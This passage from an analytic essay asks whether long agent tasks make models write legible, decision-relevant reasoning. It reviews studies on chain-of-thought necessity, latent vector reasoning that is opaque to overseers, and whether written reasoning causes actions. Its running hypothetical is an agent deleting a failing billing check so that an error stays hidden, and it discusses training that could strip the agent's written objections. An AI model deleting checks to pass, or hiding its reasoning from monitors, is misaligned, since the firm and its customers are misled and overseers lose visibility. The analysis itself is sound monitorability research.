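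Other networks learned to answer without a chain. Those with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Large language models have dozens of layers, but they can't follow long sequences silently. When He and colleagues described the problem in words to Qwen3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, none of them got more than 3 percent right without a chain, even when there were only four moves. With its full chain, the largest model got 62 percent.

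The theorems don't explain this failure, because the Qwen3 models did just as badly on two variants that a network of fixed depth can in principle solve. The models very probably had enough layers for four moves but had never learned to use them in this way. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained small networks to write down only some of the running results, the networks did no better than guessing, although combining two moves in one pass should be easy for a network that can follow 30. A model's need to write therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on its architecture, and further training could reduce the part of that need caused by what it hasn't learned.

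The same ambiguity affects the results on real mathematics. In a study by He and colleagues, open reasoning models finished their chains of thought on problems from MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition questions. The researchers then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, the models still answered between 13 and 33 percent of the questions correctly, and the largest model did best. But nobody knows the ceiling for either set, and these models had learned to write before answering, so some of the loss may come from forcing them to work in an unfamiliar way.

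He and colleagues also shuffled the sentences in the chains, which changed accuracy by less than five points because the model could still find the sentence that contained the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain, even though the answer was still present in at least a third of the shuffled chains.

None of the theorems requires a chain to be faithful or readable. A network tracking the cups could use an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 orders, and its chain would work just as well. A chain can also show every step of a calculation and still misrepresent the model's reason for doing it. The billing agent may have to write out how cents got mixed up with euros, but no theorem requires it to write that deleting the check would mislead the firm.

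### More steps, more need to write

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tried to apply the theory to ordinary benchmarks by assigning each a complexity class. Kurtulush classified two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, as "P-complete", a label for problems that theorists believe cannot be split into parallel work, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as TC⁰.

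These labels should be ignored, because a complexity class describes how the work grows as problems of one kind get longer, and a fixed list of exam questions doesn't have one. Kurtulush checked the more detailed problem types behind the labels by asking another language model to classify individual questions. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7. The theorem that inspired the study is also irrelevant to prompts of realistic length, because for the models in the study it guarantees failure only when the number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits.

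Kurtulush's comparison of questions within a single benchmark is more useful because it doesn't depend on the classes. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and its published solutions show how many calculations each takes. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B.

| Calculations in the problem | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
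| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row contains only 14 problems. Problems with more calculations may also be harder in other ways, but that probably isn't the main cause, because accuracy with a chain hardly fell. Memorised answers don't explain the pattern either, because the benefit of writing was about as large on a version of the test with different names and numbers.

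The models could write up to 2,048 tokens in one condition and only 32 in the other, so Kurtulush couldn't tell whether they benefited from the content of the text or from the extra computation. The filler experiments by He and colleagues suggest that content matters, since filler of the same length did not help their models. Kurtulush's models date from 2024, and newer ones may well manage more steps in a direct answer.

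### Can an agent make its choice in one pass?

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, makes decisions inside agent loops. Its task is closer to the billing agent's choice at step 140 than following cups or solving arithmetic problems is. The agent's software gives Jev a description of the situation, a question and a list of options. Jev returns a probability for each option after one forward pass, which takes about a fifth of a second, and never writes any text.

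Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested Jev on 738 decision questions from existing benchmarks, including sorting bank customers' queries and applying multi-step rules. They also ran a conventional model, Qwen3.8-27B, on every question, both in a single pass and with written reasoning. Jev correctly answered 97.5 percent of the 646 questions that Qwen got right in a single pass and 74 percent of the 92 that Qwen got wrong. Jev's accuracy was 99 percent on questions where Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning, but only 50 percent where Qwen needed more than 4,000.

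Yang and colleagues conclude that Jev can't make a decision that a language model makes only by writing out intermediate steps. That is too strong, because Jev gets 74 percent of such questions right, even if some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Part of the gap also comes from how they sorted the questions, since a question that one single-pass model gets wrong is likely to be hard for another. Jev's accuracy also declines as Qwen's reasoning gets longer, which is better evidence because it shows that Jev tends to miss the questions for which writing matters most.

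In controlled tests of what Jev can do in a single pass, they gave it logs of people joining and leaving projects. When they asked what had happened to one person on one day, Jev was always right, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. When they asked which projects the person belonged to after 16 changes, it was right only 53 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the length of the log. After they removed everyone else's entries, it was right every time. One pass was therefore enough to combine 16 changes, but Jev had trouble separating them from similar records.

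The migration as a whole may require written reasoning even if the choice at step 140, whether to delete the failed check, doesn't. To diagnose the fault in the billing job, the agent has to connect the failed check with a currency conversion 80 steps earlier, in a log full of similar conversions. This resembles the question about a person's final projects, so written reasoning should help a great deal. Deciding whether to delete the check may be closer to looking up a single entry. The agent only has to recognise that the check protects the accuracy of customers' bills and that deleting it would hide an error from the firm. A model that has read a lot about accounting and dishonesty may recognise this as easily as it recognises a query about a lost bank card.

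The choice would be harder to make without written reasoning if it depended on several events. For example, a manager might give permission at step 20 to remove failing checks and withdraw it at step 90, while the scaffold's notes include only the permission. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by adding to the log a summary that omitted the latest change. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it in 61 to 100 percent of cases, even though the log contradicted it. Qwen3.8-27B with written reasoning rejected 95 percent of such summaries when asked to check them.

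Jev was also poor at detecting when it was likely to be wrong. Its confidence helped somewhat in predicting its own mistakes, but hardly at all in predicting those it copied from an outdated summary. When Yang and colleagues let it hand difficult questions to a stronger model, it handed over only 3 of the 40 benchmark questions it got wrong. An agent that wrote out its reasoning only when a decision seemed difficult might therefore fail to do so when it was relying on a bad summary.

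*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without written reasoning by how long the same tasks take people. But human time is a poor guide to how many steps a task requires in sequence. A person might need an hour to compare two lists of 500 names, although a network can make many of the comparisons in parallel. The same person could follow 20 swaps of five cups in under a minute, even though each swap depends on the one before. We therefore can't tell from a time horizon whether an agent has to write before it decides to delete a check.

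### Thinking in something other than text

Filler tokens are the mildest way to get more thinking out of a model without readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that recent models could do better at mathematics without a chain of thought if they were given filler tokens or saw the problem more than once. Filler gives the network more places to work in parallel but no additional layers. As He and colleagues point out, it can replace a chain of thought only on work that splits into parallel parts. The billing agent might use filler to compare 200 pairs of totals at once, but couldn't use it to trace a long series of causes and effects.

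Latent reasoning is a more serious problem for the premise. In a design that Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model doesn't turn its internal state into a token. It feeds the state straight back into the first layer as a vector, and repeats this as often as it needs. The theorems about serial work still apply, so the number of vectors has to grow with a serial task just as the number of tokens would. But the model no longer has to write. If people can't read the vectors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an opaque serial depth of

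O(L · T_cot(log T + log D))

where T_cot is the number of vectors in the chain of thought. A model like Gemma 3 27B that reasoned in 1,000 such vectors could have an opaque serial depth of more than 11 million. Recurrent layers, which hand their state on from one token to the next, also let hidden depth grow with the length of the text.

Memory matters even more for long jobs. Suppose the scaffold stored the billing agent's notes as internal vectors instead of sentences. Each step could then build on the hidden results of all the steps before it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that neither the number of layers nor the length of the text would limit the depth of this hidden computation. The longer the job, the more the agent could work out in a form that nobody can read, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

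Ordinary transformers also form conclusions that they never write down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists the words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. While the model counted, the tool listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In tests of the model's alignment, the tool listed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the output didn't explicitly express such thoughts.

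These internal words seem to serve some of the purposes that the argument assigns to writing. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still produced fluent text but did poorly at more complex reasoning inside its forward passes. Anthropic, which develops Claude, similarly reports that the model could still hold a normal conversation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The tool gives only a rough picture, since it looks for concepts that fit into a single token and produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Still, it shows that people may be able to read part of a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't write it down.

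In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They did not directly train how it behaved when nobody interrupted, but that behaviour improved too. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the model's internal state, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed them. Values that a model would express on reflection can apparently influence its actions, as proponents of the argument hope, but here they did so without any written deliberation. If a billing agent left the check alone for this reason, it might have done the same in a job of only five steps.

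## Do agents write out more reasoning as their tasks get longer?

The argument's third premise is that scaffolds carry an agent's work from step to step as text. This is largely true, and the engineers who build long-running agents have published detailed accounts of what that text contains. But more text doesn't have to mean more deliberation, because an agent can write thousands of words of plans, notes and reports without considering whether it should take its next action.

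### Where an agent writes

At step 140, the scaffold sends the billing agent's model its instructions, the recent history and the result of the failed check. The model writes some reasoning, for instance that the March invoices are the most likely source of the mismatch. It then writes a command to look them up. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

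This way of alternating thoughts with actions comes from *ReAct* (2022), which introduced it as a method of prompting. If A is the set of actions open to an agent and L is everything it could write in ordinary language, a ReAct agent chooses from the larger set

Â = A ∪ L

A thought is then one more move the agent can make. It doesn't change the database, but the model reads it before the next move.

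It wasn't clear that the written thoughts helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success on simulated household tasks to prompt examples that closely resembled the task, not to alternating reasoning with action. The result may not hold for today's reasoning models, but it shows that an agent can write a thought before every action and succeed for another reason.

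Long jobs give an agent other occasions to write.

| Occasion | Example from the billing job | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Reasons for repairing the fault instead of deleting the check | Deliberation |
| At the start of the job | A to-do list of tables to copy | Record-keeping |
| When the history gets too long | A summary of the first 120 steps | Record-keeping |
| When a second agent takes over part of the work | A brief to compare the March totals | Communication |
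| When a person has to approve or review the work | A report to the billing staff | Communication |

Record-keeping preserves what the agent has done, what it has found and what it still has to do. Communication is text for a person or another agent. Much of what an agent writes before an action isn't deliberation either, because the agent is only working out which command to run. Any of these texts can include some deliberation, and a report to the staff may give excellent reasons. But a scaffold can require notes and reports in a fixed format, and an agent can produce them without ever considering an alternative.

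### What developers make agents write

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a job outgrows the window, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", according to Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat. An agent on such a job therefore has to keep some records. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a memory tool for this purpose and a way to edit what stays in the window.

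*Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's advice, describes an agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps by keeping notes on its objectives, the regions it had explored and its combat strategies. It also describes sub-agents that may each use tens of thousands of tokens on a search but typically pass only 1,000 to 2,000 back to the lead agent. If a sub-agent weighed reasons for and against something, the lead agent would see at most a condensed version. Notes that record the necessary facts can also leave out reasons, such as why the firm wanted the check.

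In March 2026, Anthropic described a scaffold that builds whole applications over several hours. A planning agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A second agent writes the code one feature at a time, and a third clicks through the running program as a user would and reports faults. Before each stretch of coding, the second and third agents exchange files until they agree on what will count as finished.

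When an engineer asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games, the planner specified 16 features in ten stretches of work. The agreement for the third stretch alone listed 27 criteria. A single agent given the same request produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The larger scaffold's game worked but cost more than 20 times as much to make.

The extra writing clearly helped, but it consisted of specifications, test criteria and fault reports. The engineer's scaffold required the coding agent to explain how someone could verify its work, which is a kind of justification, but it didn't require any agent to consider whether a feature might harm anyone.

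*Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one context builds something and a separate one judges it against a goal or a list of criteria. A firm could include honesty towards customers among the criteria, so that the agent's work would be judged on it. But this would apply the firm's values, whether or not the model endorsed them.

One episode in Anthropic's account does look like deliberation. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, reasoned that they weren't important and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times before its judgments became reasonable.

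Scaffolds required less writing from agents as the models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so an earlier scaffold cleared the context window and started a fresh agent from a handoff note. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer dropped the handoffs. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into separate stretches and had the evaluator run once at the end. The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the coder started building with no specification and produced a less complete application. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that scaffolds in general rely on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions can become outdated.

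Anthropic doesn't report how much reasoning the newer models wrote unprompted, so some of the planning may have moved into their chains of thought. But the amount of writing a scaffold requires evidently depends on the model as well as the task, and a better model can do the same task with less required writing.

### Computation through actions

An agent can also get past the limits of a single forward pass by acting instead of deliberating. The billing agent can find where the totals diverge by writing a ten-line script that compares the two databases table by table and prints the first mismatch. The computer then carries out hundreds of dependent steps, and the model reads one line of output. An agent could also use a script to track a thousand swaps of the five cups. The intermediate results must be stored outside the forward pass, but a file or database can hold them as well as written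 reasoning can.

Even without a script, the agent can change a currency setting, run the check, read the new total and change the setting again. Each result goes back into the model's first layer, as a written thought would, so the agent can carry out a serial computation through its actions and their results without writing any reasoning between them.

This is the main objection to the third premise, and I think it succeeds against the claim that long serial work requires deliberation. An agent that computes through its actions still leaves a record. A reviewer can read the script and see that a command deletes a check, but the record doesn't have to include the agent's reason for deleting it.

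Tools can't decide some questions for an agent, such as whether it is acceptable to hide a billing error from customers. A defender of the argument could point to these questions, but a familiar moral judgment may fit into a single forward pass, so the model may not need to write anything out to make one. Tools can take over the long calculations, where the case for writing out reasoning is strongest, and leave the model with judgments, where that case is weaker.

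### Tasks are longer, but is there more reasoning?

Agents can complete longer tasks than they used to. METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026 using more tasks. At 50 percent success, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. In March 2026, METR made a correction, explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A full 20 percent reduction would still leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, more than four times the original figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

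The best models have since reached the limit of what the tests can measure. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists its current estimates, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026.

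These figures count human working time, so they can't tell us how much an agent writes. The total amount of reasoning in a job is

R = N × q × r

where N is the number of steps, q is the share of steps at which the agent reasons, and r is the average number of tokens it writes when it does. An agent that writes 150 tokens of reasoning at each of 200 steps produces 30,000 tokens. If a job has 2,000 steps and the agent reasons at only three in ten, it produces 90,000. Its total reasoning has tripled, but the average per step has fallen from 150 tokens to 45. For the argument it also matters which steps get the reasoning.

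None of the studies cited here tracks q or r across successive generations of models on the same long tasks, which would test the trend most directly. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers only current models. It reports how many reasoning tokens each model wrote per run on several benchmarks, including AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps.

| Model | Success on AppWorld | Reasoning tokens per run |
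|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium setting | 91.1% | 1,002 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.7% | 3,016 |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0% | 2,751 |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.6% | 17,142 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.5% | 4,425 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.2% | 3,134 |

The most successful model wrote the least, while GLM-5.3 wrote 17 times as much and did worse. Models divide text into tokens differently, so small differences in the last column mean little. Comparing developers also can't reveal a trend over time. But the table does show that capable agents don't all need to write the same amount of reasoning to do a task.

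### Planning too often and acting too little

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should stop to plan. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a plan at every step, at regular intervals or never, while it explored a partly hidden network or played Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. In both settings, it did best when it planned at regular intervals. In the network, it retraced its own path most often when it planned at every step. Paglieri and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a set of text-based games.

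Their explanation is that a new plan costs more than the time and tokens needed to write it, because it may also contradict the last one. They express this cost as

C = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are good, but a stream of mediocre plans keeps changing the agent's direction. They didn't measure this cost directly and used the retraced steps as a sign of it.

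Plans also become less useful as circumstances change, so an agent on a long job has to make new ones. If plans go out of date at a steady rate, a job with ten times as many steps needs about ten times as many plans, and the agent plans at the same share of steps.

When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples with plans at varied intervals and then used reinforcement learning. It slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model in Crafter while writing 85 percent fewer tokens.

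When Paglieri and colleagues increased the penalty for planning, the agent wrote less with little loss of performance, and they suggest that it had absorbed some of the planning into its weights. Such training can turn reasoned behaviour into fast behaviour, so an agent might act on a value without deliberating during the job. The researchers still see a use for written plans, because people can steer the agent by supplying their own. The agent collected diamonds in Crafter when it followed a person's plans, but never did so alone.

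Agents can also reason when they should be checking their environment. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software faults. They had a language model score each run from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from its environment. Some agents kept adding to plans they didn't carry out. Others sent several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or stopped because of a predicted outcome they never checked. In the billing job, an agent might write three pages on possible causes of the mismatch without opening the March invoices.

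Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models, and models with higher scores fixed fewer faults. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the failures, since a model that can't solve a problem may both fail and write at length about it. Overthinking in this sense also differs from writing a lot. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.4 on its high reasoning setting and 2.8 on its low one, and it fixed more faults on the high setting. When Cuadron and colleagues gave the high-setting model a built-in format for calling tools, its score fell to about 1.1 and its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent. A similar change on another benchmark raised the success rate only from 36 to 41 percent.

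These models all date from early 2025 or before. The study also shows why a business might choose less reasoning to save money. o1 fixed 29.1 percent of the faults for $1,400 on the high reasoning setting and 21 percent for $400 on the low one. Running the low setting twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3 percent for $800.

### Skipping the routine steps

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Fast and Slow* that agents should vary how deeply they reason from step to step. For example, an agent that has just opened a bathroom door to search the bathroom doesn't need to think before it walks in. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to choose among four levels of reasoning. At the lowest level it acts immediately, and at the highest it imagines the consequences of several possible actions.

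The agent started with a balanced mix of reasoning levels, but standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome of the whole run, pushed it towards the deepest level at every step. Yang and colleagues instead gave more credit to whichever level made the model most confident in an action that had led to success. Their agent succeeded 82.3 percent of the time, 14 percentage points more than with standard training, and used 62 percent fewer tokens.

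Cheng and colleagues also saw reasoning grow during training. When they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a model they had already taught to skip some of its reasoning, its reasoning on AppWorld rose from 3,330 to 8,574 tokens per run. To counter this, they developed a method called RACE, which removes the reasoning from one step of a successful run and measures whether that step's action and the later ones become much less likely. If they don't, RACE trains the model to act without fresh reasoning at that point. The table compares the result with a conventional training process for the same model, Qwen3.5-9B.

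| Benchmark | Steps skipped with RACE | Reasoning tokens per run, conventional → RACE | Success, conventional → RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science tasks in a simulated world | 70% | 2,073 → 1,403 | 74.6% → 73.3% |
| Online shopping | 56% | 2,702 → 535 | 52.0% → 53.4% |
| AppWorld | 52% | 3,545 → 1,900 | 65.3% → 65.1% |
| Answering questions by searching | 6% | 2,163 → 822 | 35.8% → 35.0% |

The agent could drop much of its reasoning with almost no loss in performance, but how often it skipped reasoning depended on the task. When searching for information, it still reasoned at 94 percent of steps, although more briefly. In the science tasks, it reasoned at fewer steps after reinforcement learning but wrote about twice as much at the steps where it still reasoned. Judging by the researchers' averages, runs lasted only about 7 to 17 steps, so the method may work differently on a 200-step task.

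Rewarding success alone therefore makes an agent reason more, while the cost of tokens gives developers a reason to train it to reason less. I expect total reasoning to keep growing as tasks get longer, because there is a limit to how much reasoning can be cut. RACE cut it by between a third and four-fifths, while METR's horizons grew about fivefold among models released in 2025. But the share of steps with fresh reasoning could easily fall at the same time. The method in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) would replace all written reasoning with a fixed number of internal vectors at each step.

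A low share matters less if the reasoning from one step also guides later ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this by deleting all the reasoning after a certain point in a successful run and having the model choose each later action again. It could often still choose the original action, sometimes for several steps and sometimes only for one. The earlier actions and their results also stayed in the text, so the model may have relied partly on those.

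An agent that decides at step 20 never to remove a check without asking could still follow that decision at step 140, but only if the written decision stays in its context for those 120 steps. The scaffold that Paglieri and colleagues used kept at most 16 observations and discarded each plan when the agent wrote a new one.

RACE's rule for what reasoning to skip could also work against the argument. RACE keeps reasoning that makes the actions in a successful run more likely, and it counts a run as successful if the agent earned the task's reward. Suppose a firm rewards the billing agent whenever all checks pass. In one run, the agent writes that deleting the check would hide an error from customers, then deletes it anyway and earns the reward. Removing the objection would probably make the deletion more likely, so RACE would train the agent to leave it out.

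## Does the written reasoning determine what the agent does?

Suppose at step 140 the billing agent writes that deleting the check would hide an error from the firm, and then leaves the check alone. The argument's fourth premise is that the agent leaves the check alone because of what it wrote. The log can't confirm this, because it would look the same in three cases.

The sentence may have helped determine the choice, if the model had no firm preference until it wrote the sentence and read it back. Or the model may have decided to leave the check several hundred tokens earlier, and the sentence only describes that decision. Or the sentence may be unrelated to the choice. An agent instructed to remark on honesty before every change would write such a sentence whichever option it took.

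Researchers have two main ways to tell these cases apart. They can cut the reasoning short and make the model choose immediately, which shows whether it needed the rest. They can also alter the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. Most of this work uses exam questions, but one recent study applied both methods to an agent.

### An agent in a small maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine maze drawn with text characters. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, reasoned in writing, and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

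They wanted to know whether the agent's moves fitted what it seemed to know and prefer. To estimate what it knew, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal state, to work out where the agent was, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. To estimate what it preferred, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain an agent's choices. These are preferences between positions in a maze, not moral values.

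The value of a move is an average over the situations the agent might be in:

V(a) = Σ q(s) × g(s, a)

Here q(s) is the probability that the probes give to situation s, and g(s, a) is the estimated value of the position that move a leads to from there. The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move:

R = V(best move) − V(move made)

Suppose the probes assign probability 1 to the agent being on a square where moving up leads to a position worth 4, moving right leads to one worth 2, and the other two moves lead to positions worth 0. If the agent moves right, the gap is 2.

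The researchers calculated the gap twice for each decision, once with the move the model made when forced to act before writing anything, and once with the move it made after reasoning. They also estimated how much value the agent would gain from knowing its exact situation. Adding that value to the gap gives the total expected loss.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
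|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by 43 percent, but the probes detected no sign that it gave the agent more precise knowledge of the maze. In situations absent from the probes' training data, they identified the agent's exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

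But the loss of precision could have shrunk the gap. Suppose the probes can't distinguish the square in the example from another where moving left is worth 4, moving right is worth 2 and the other moves are worth nothing. If they give each square a probability of one half, then up, left and right are all worth 2 on average. The agent that moves right would then have a gap of zero, although its move is the same and still loses 2 in either square. The loss would only have shifted from the first row of the table to the second. The measured total fell by about 15 percent, and by only 4 percent in situations that were new to the probes.

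The estimates of the agent's preferences are also weak. They predicted 29.2 percent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted the two sets of preferences separately, so the fall in the gap may partly reflect differences between the fits. The fall is therefore modest evidence that reasoning shapes action. The study's other experiments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on these estimates.

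### When does the choice settle?

For 1,276 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move at each one. They counted a choice as settled once the model's preferred move no longer changed at any later point. The median choice settled 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained a clear announcement of the move, and the preference almost always settled before that announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

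A person monitoring the text would therefore usually learn the agent's choice well after the agent could have acted on it. The text is also misleading, because much of what looks like working out a move came after the agent had in effect picked one. Before the choice settled, the agent described the grid in about two-thirds of its sentences and worked on the problem in a quarter. Afterwards, it worked on the problem in 45 percent.

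The model was still choosing during the first half of its reasoning, though. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The point of settling can also only be identified in hindsight. If an agent picks a move, checks it carefully and finds nothing wrong, the measure counts the choice as settled before the check, even if the check could have changed it. When the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still had a 9 percent chance of switching at least once more.

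The model's preference settled later in longer reasoning traces. In the shortest quarter of traces, it settled about a third of the way through, compared with 60 percent of the way through in the longest quarter.

### Borrowed reasoning

To test whether the written reasoning causes the move, Okcu and colleagues took the maze from one decision and attached the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had moved in a different direction. They then made the model choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the maze it was given. This held whether they borrowed the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning.

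A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers interrupted the model and added a remark that it should double-check and that its second-choice move was correct. When the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was still below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested move. Even at 0.95 or higher, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in under 10 percent of cases.

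So the written reasoning can still change a choice that has settled. If the model had only been reporting a decision made elsewhere, a false sentence in its reasoning should have made little difference. Editing the model's internal state directly worked much less well. Pushing that state towards a particular move succeeded 3.6 percent of the time, no better than pushing it in a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in about 21 percent of cases. The researchers note that other edits might have worked better.

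These experiments show that text can control the choice, but the premise requires more than that. The model had to answer immediately after reading the borrowed reasoning, so it could not notice that the reasoning described a different situation. An agent in ordinary use also writes its own reasoning, and an internal preference may determine what it writes. The text would then pass on that preference without having created it.

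The maze is also much simpler than the billing agent's task. Okcu and colleagues used one layout with 39 open squares, in which every move has a predictable result and a computer can work out the best one. The billing agent can't see the whole database at once, doesn't know what each command will do, and relies on notes from steps it took hours ago. Deleting a check may cost customers money, whereas a wrong turn in the maze only adds a few moves. The maze also gives the agent no reason to hide its intentions. A study of one 20-billion-parameter model in this setting can show that a gap between knowledge and action exists, but not how large the gap is elsewhere.

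### Answers first, reasons afterwards

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used exam questions to study how often models keep reasoning after they have an answer. They tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its internal state partway through the reasoning, and asked another language model to predict it from the text alone. They called the reasoning performative when the probe could predict the answer well before the other model could.

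One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 predicted the answer with more than 90 percent confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's confidence did not change.

Performative reasoning was common on a set of mostly factual questions and much rarer on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model found it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the score fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so even on hard questions the answer emerged in its text and its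 internal state at somewhat different rates.

When a model wrote that it had made a mistake or wanted to reconsider, it had usually been uncertain. Such remarks were about twice as common, per step of reasoning, in DeepSeek-R1's less confident answers as in those where the probe was confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues couldn't show that a particular remark caused a particular change of mind. The internal shift tended to come before the remark in some tests and after it in others, and the results depended on how they set the thresholds.

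Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three smaller models after every sentence. They kept only problems that a model got wrong without reasoning, so the text must have contributed something. In most cases the final answer emerged abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the most important sentence typically raised the model's confidence more than four times as much as the second most important. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary and describe the reasoning after it as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

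They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a set of hard competition problems. The model kept its original answer 61 percent of the time when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and 95 percent of the time when they altered a fifth of those after it. The comparison is a little unfair because in the first case they also deleted everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text from which to recover. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary, the model gave a different answer 28 percent of the time, so the later text had some effect.

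Scalena and colleagues add that the later text might have uses that their test can't detect, such as supporting what the model does in later turns. For example, the billing agent might decide in a single forward pass to leave a failing check alone, and only then write that deleting it would hide an error. That sentence comes too late to affect the choice at step 140. But if it stays in the agent's context and another check fails at step 180, the agent will read it before choosing again, and it can help determine that choice.

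### Does the effect shrink on harder problems?

The argument holds only if the written reasoning matters more as problems get harder, because long tasks are supposed to contain the hard ones. The results from DeepSeek-R1 support this. But Scalena and colleagues found that how early a model reached its final answer depended more on the kind of model than on the kind of problem. Gemma-4-26B often reached its final answer after only 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took between 43 and 68 percent. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b settled on its moves halfway through its reasoning, which falls within that range.

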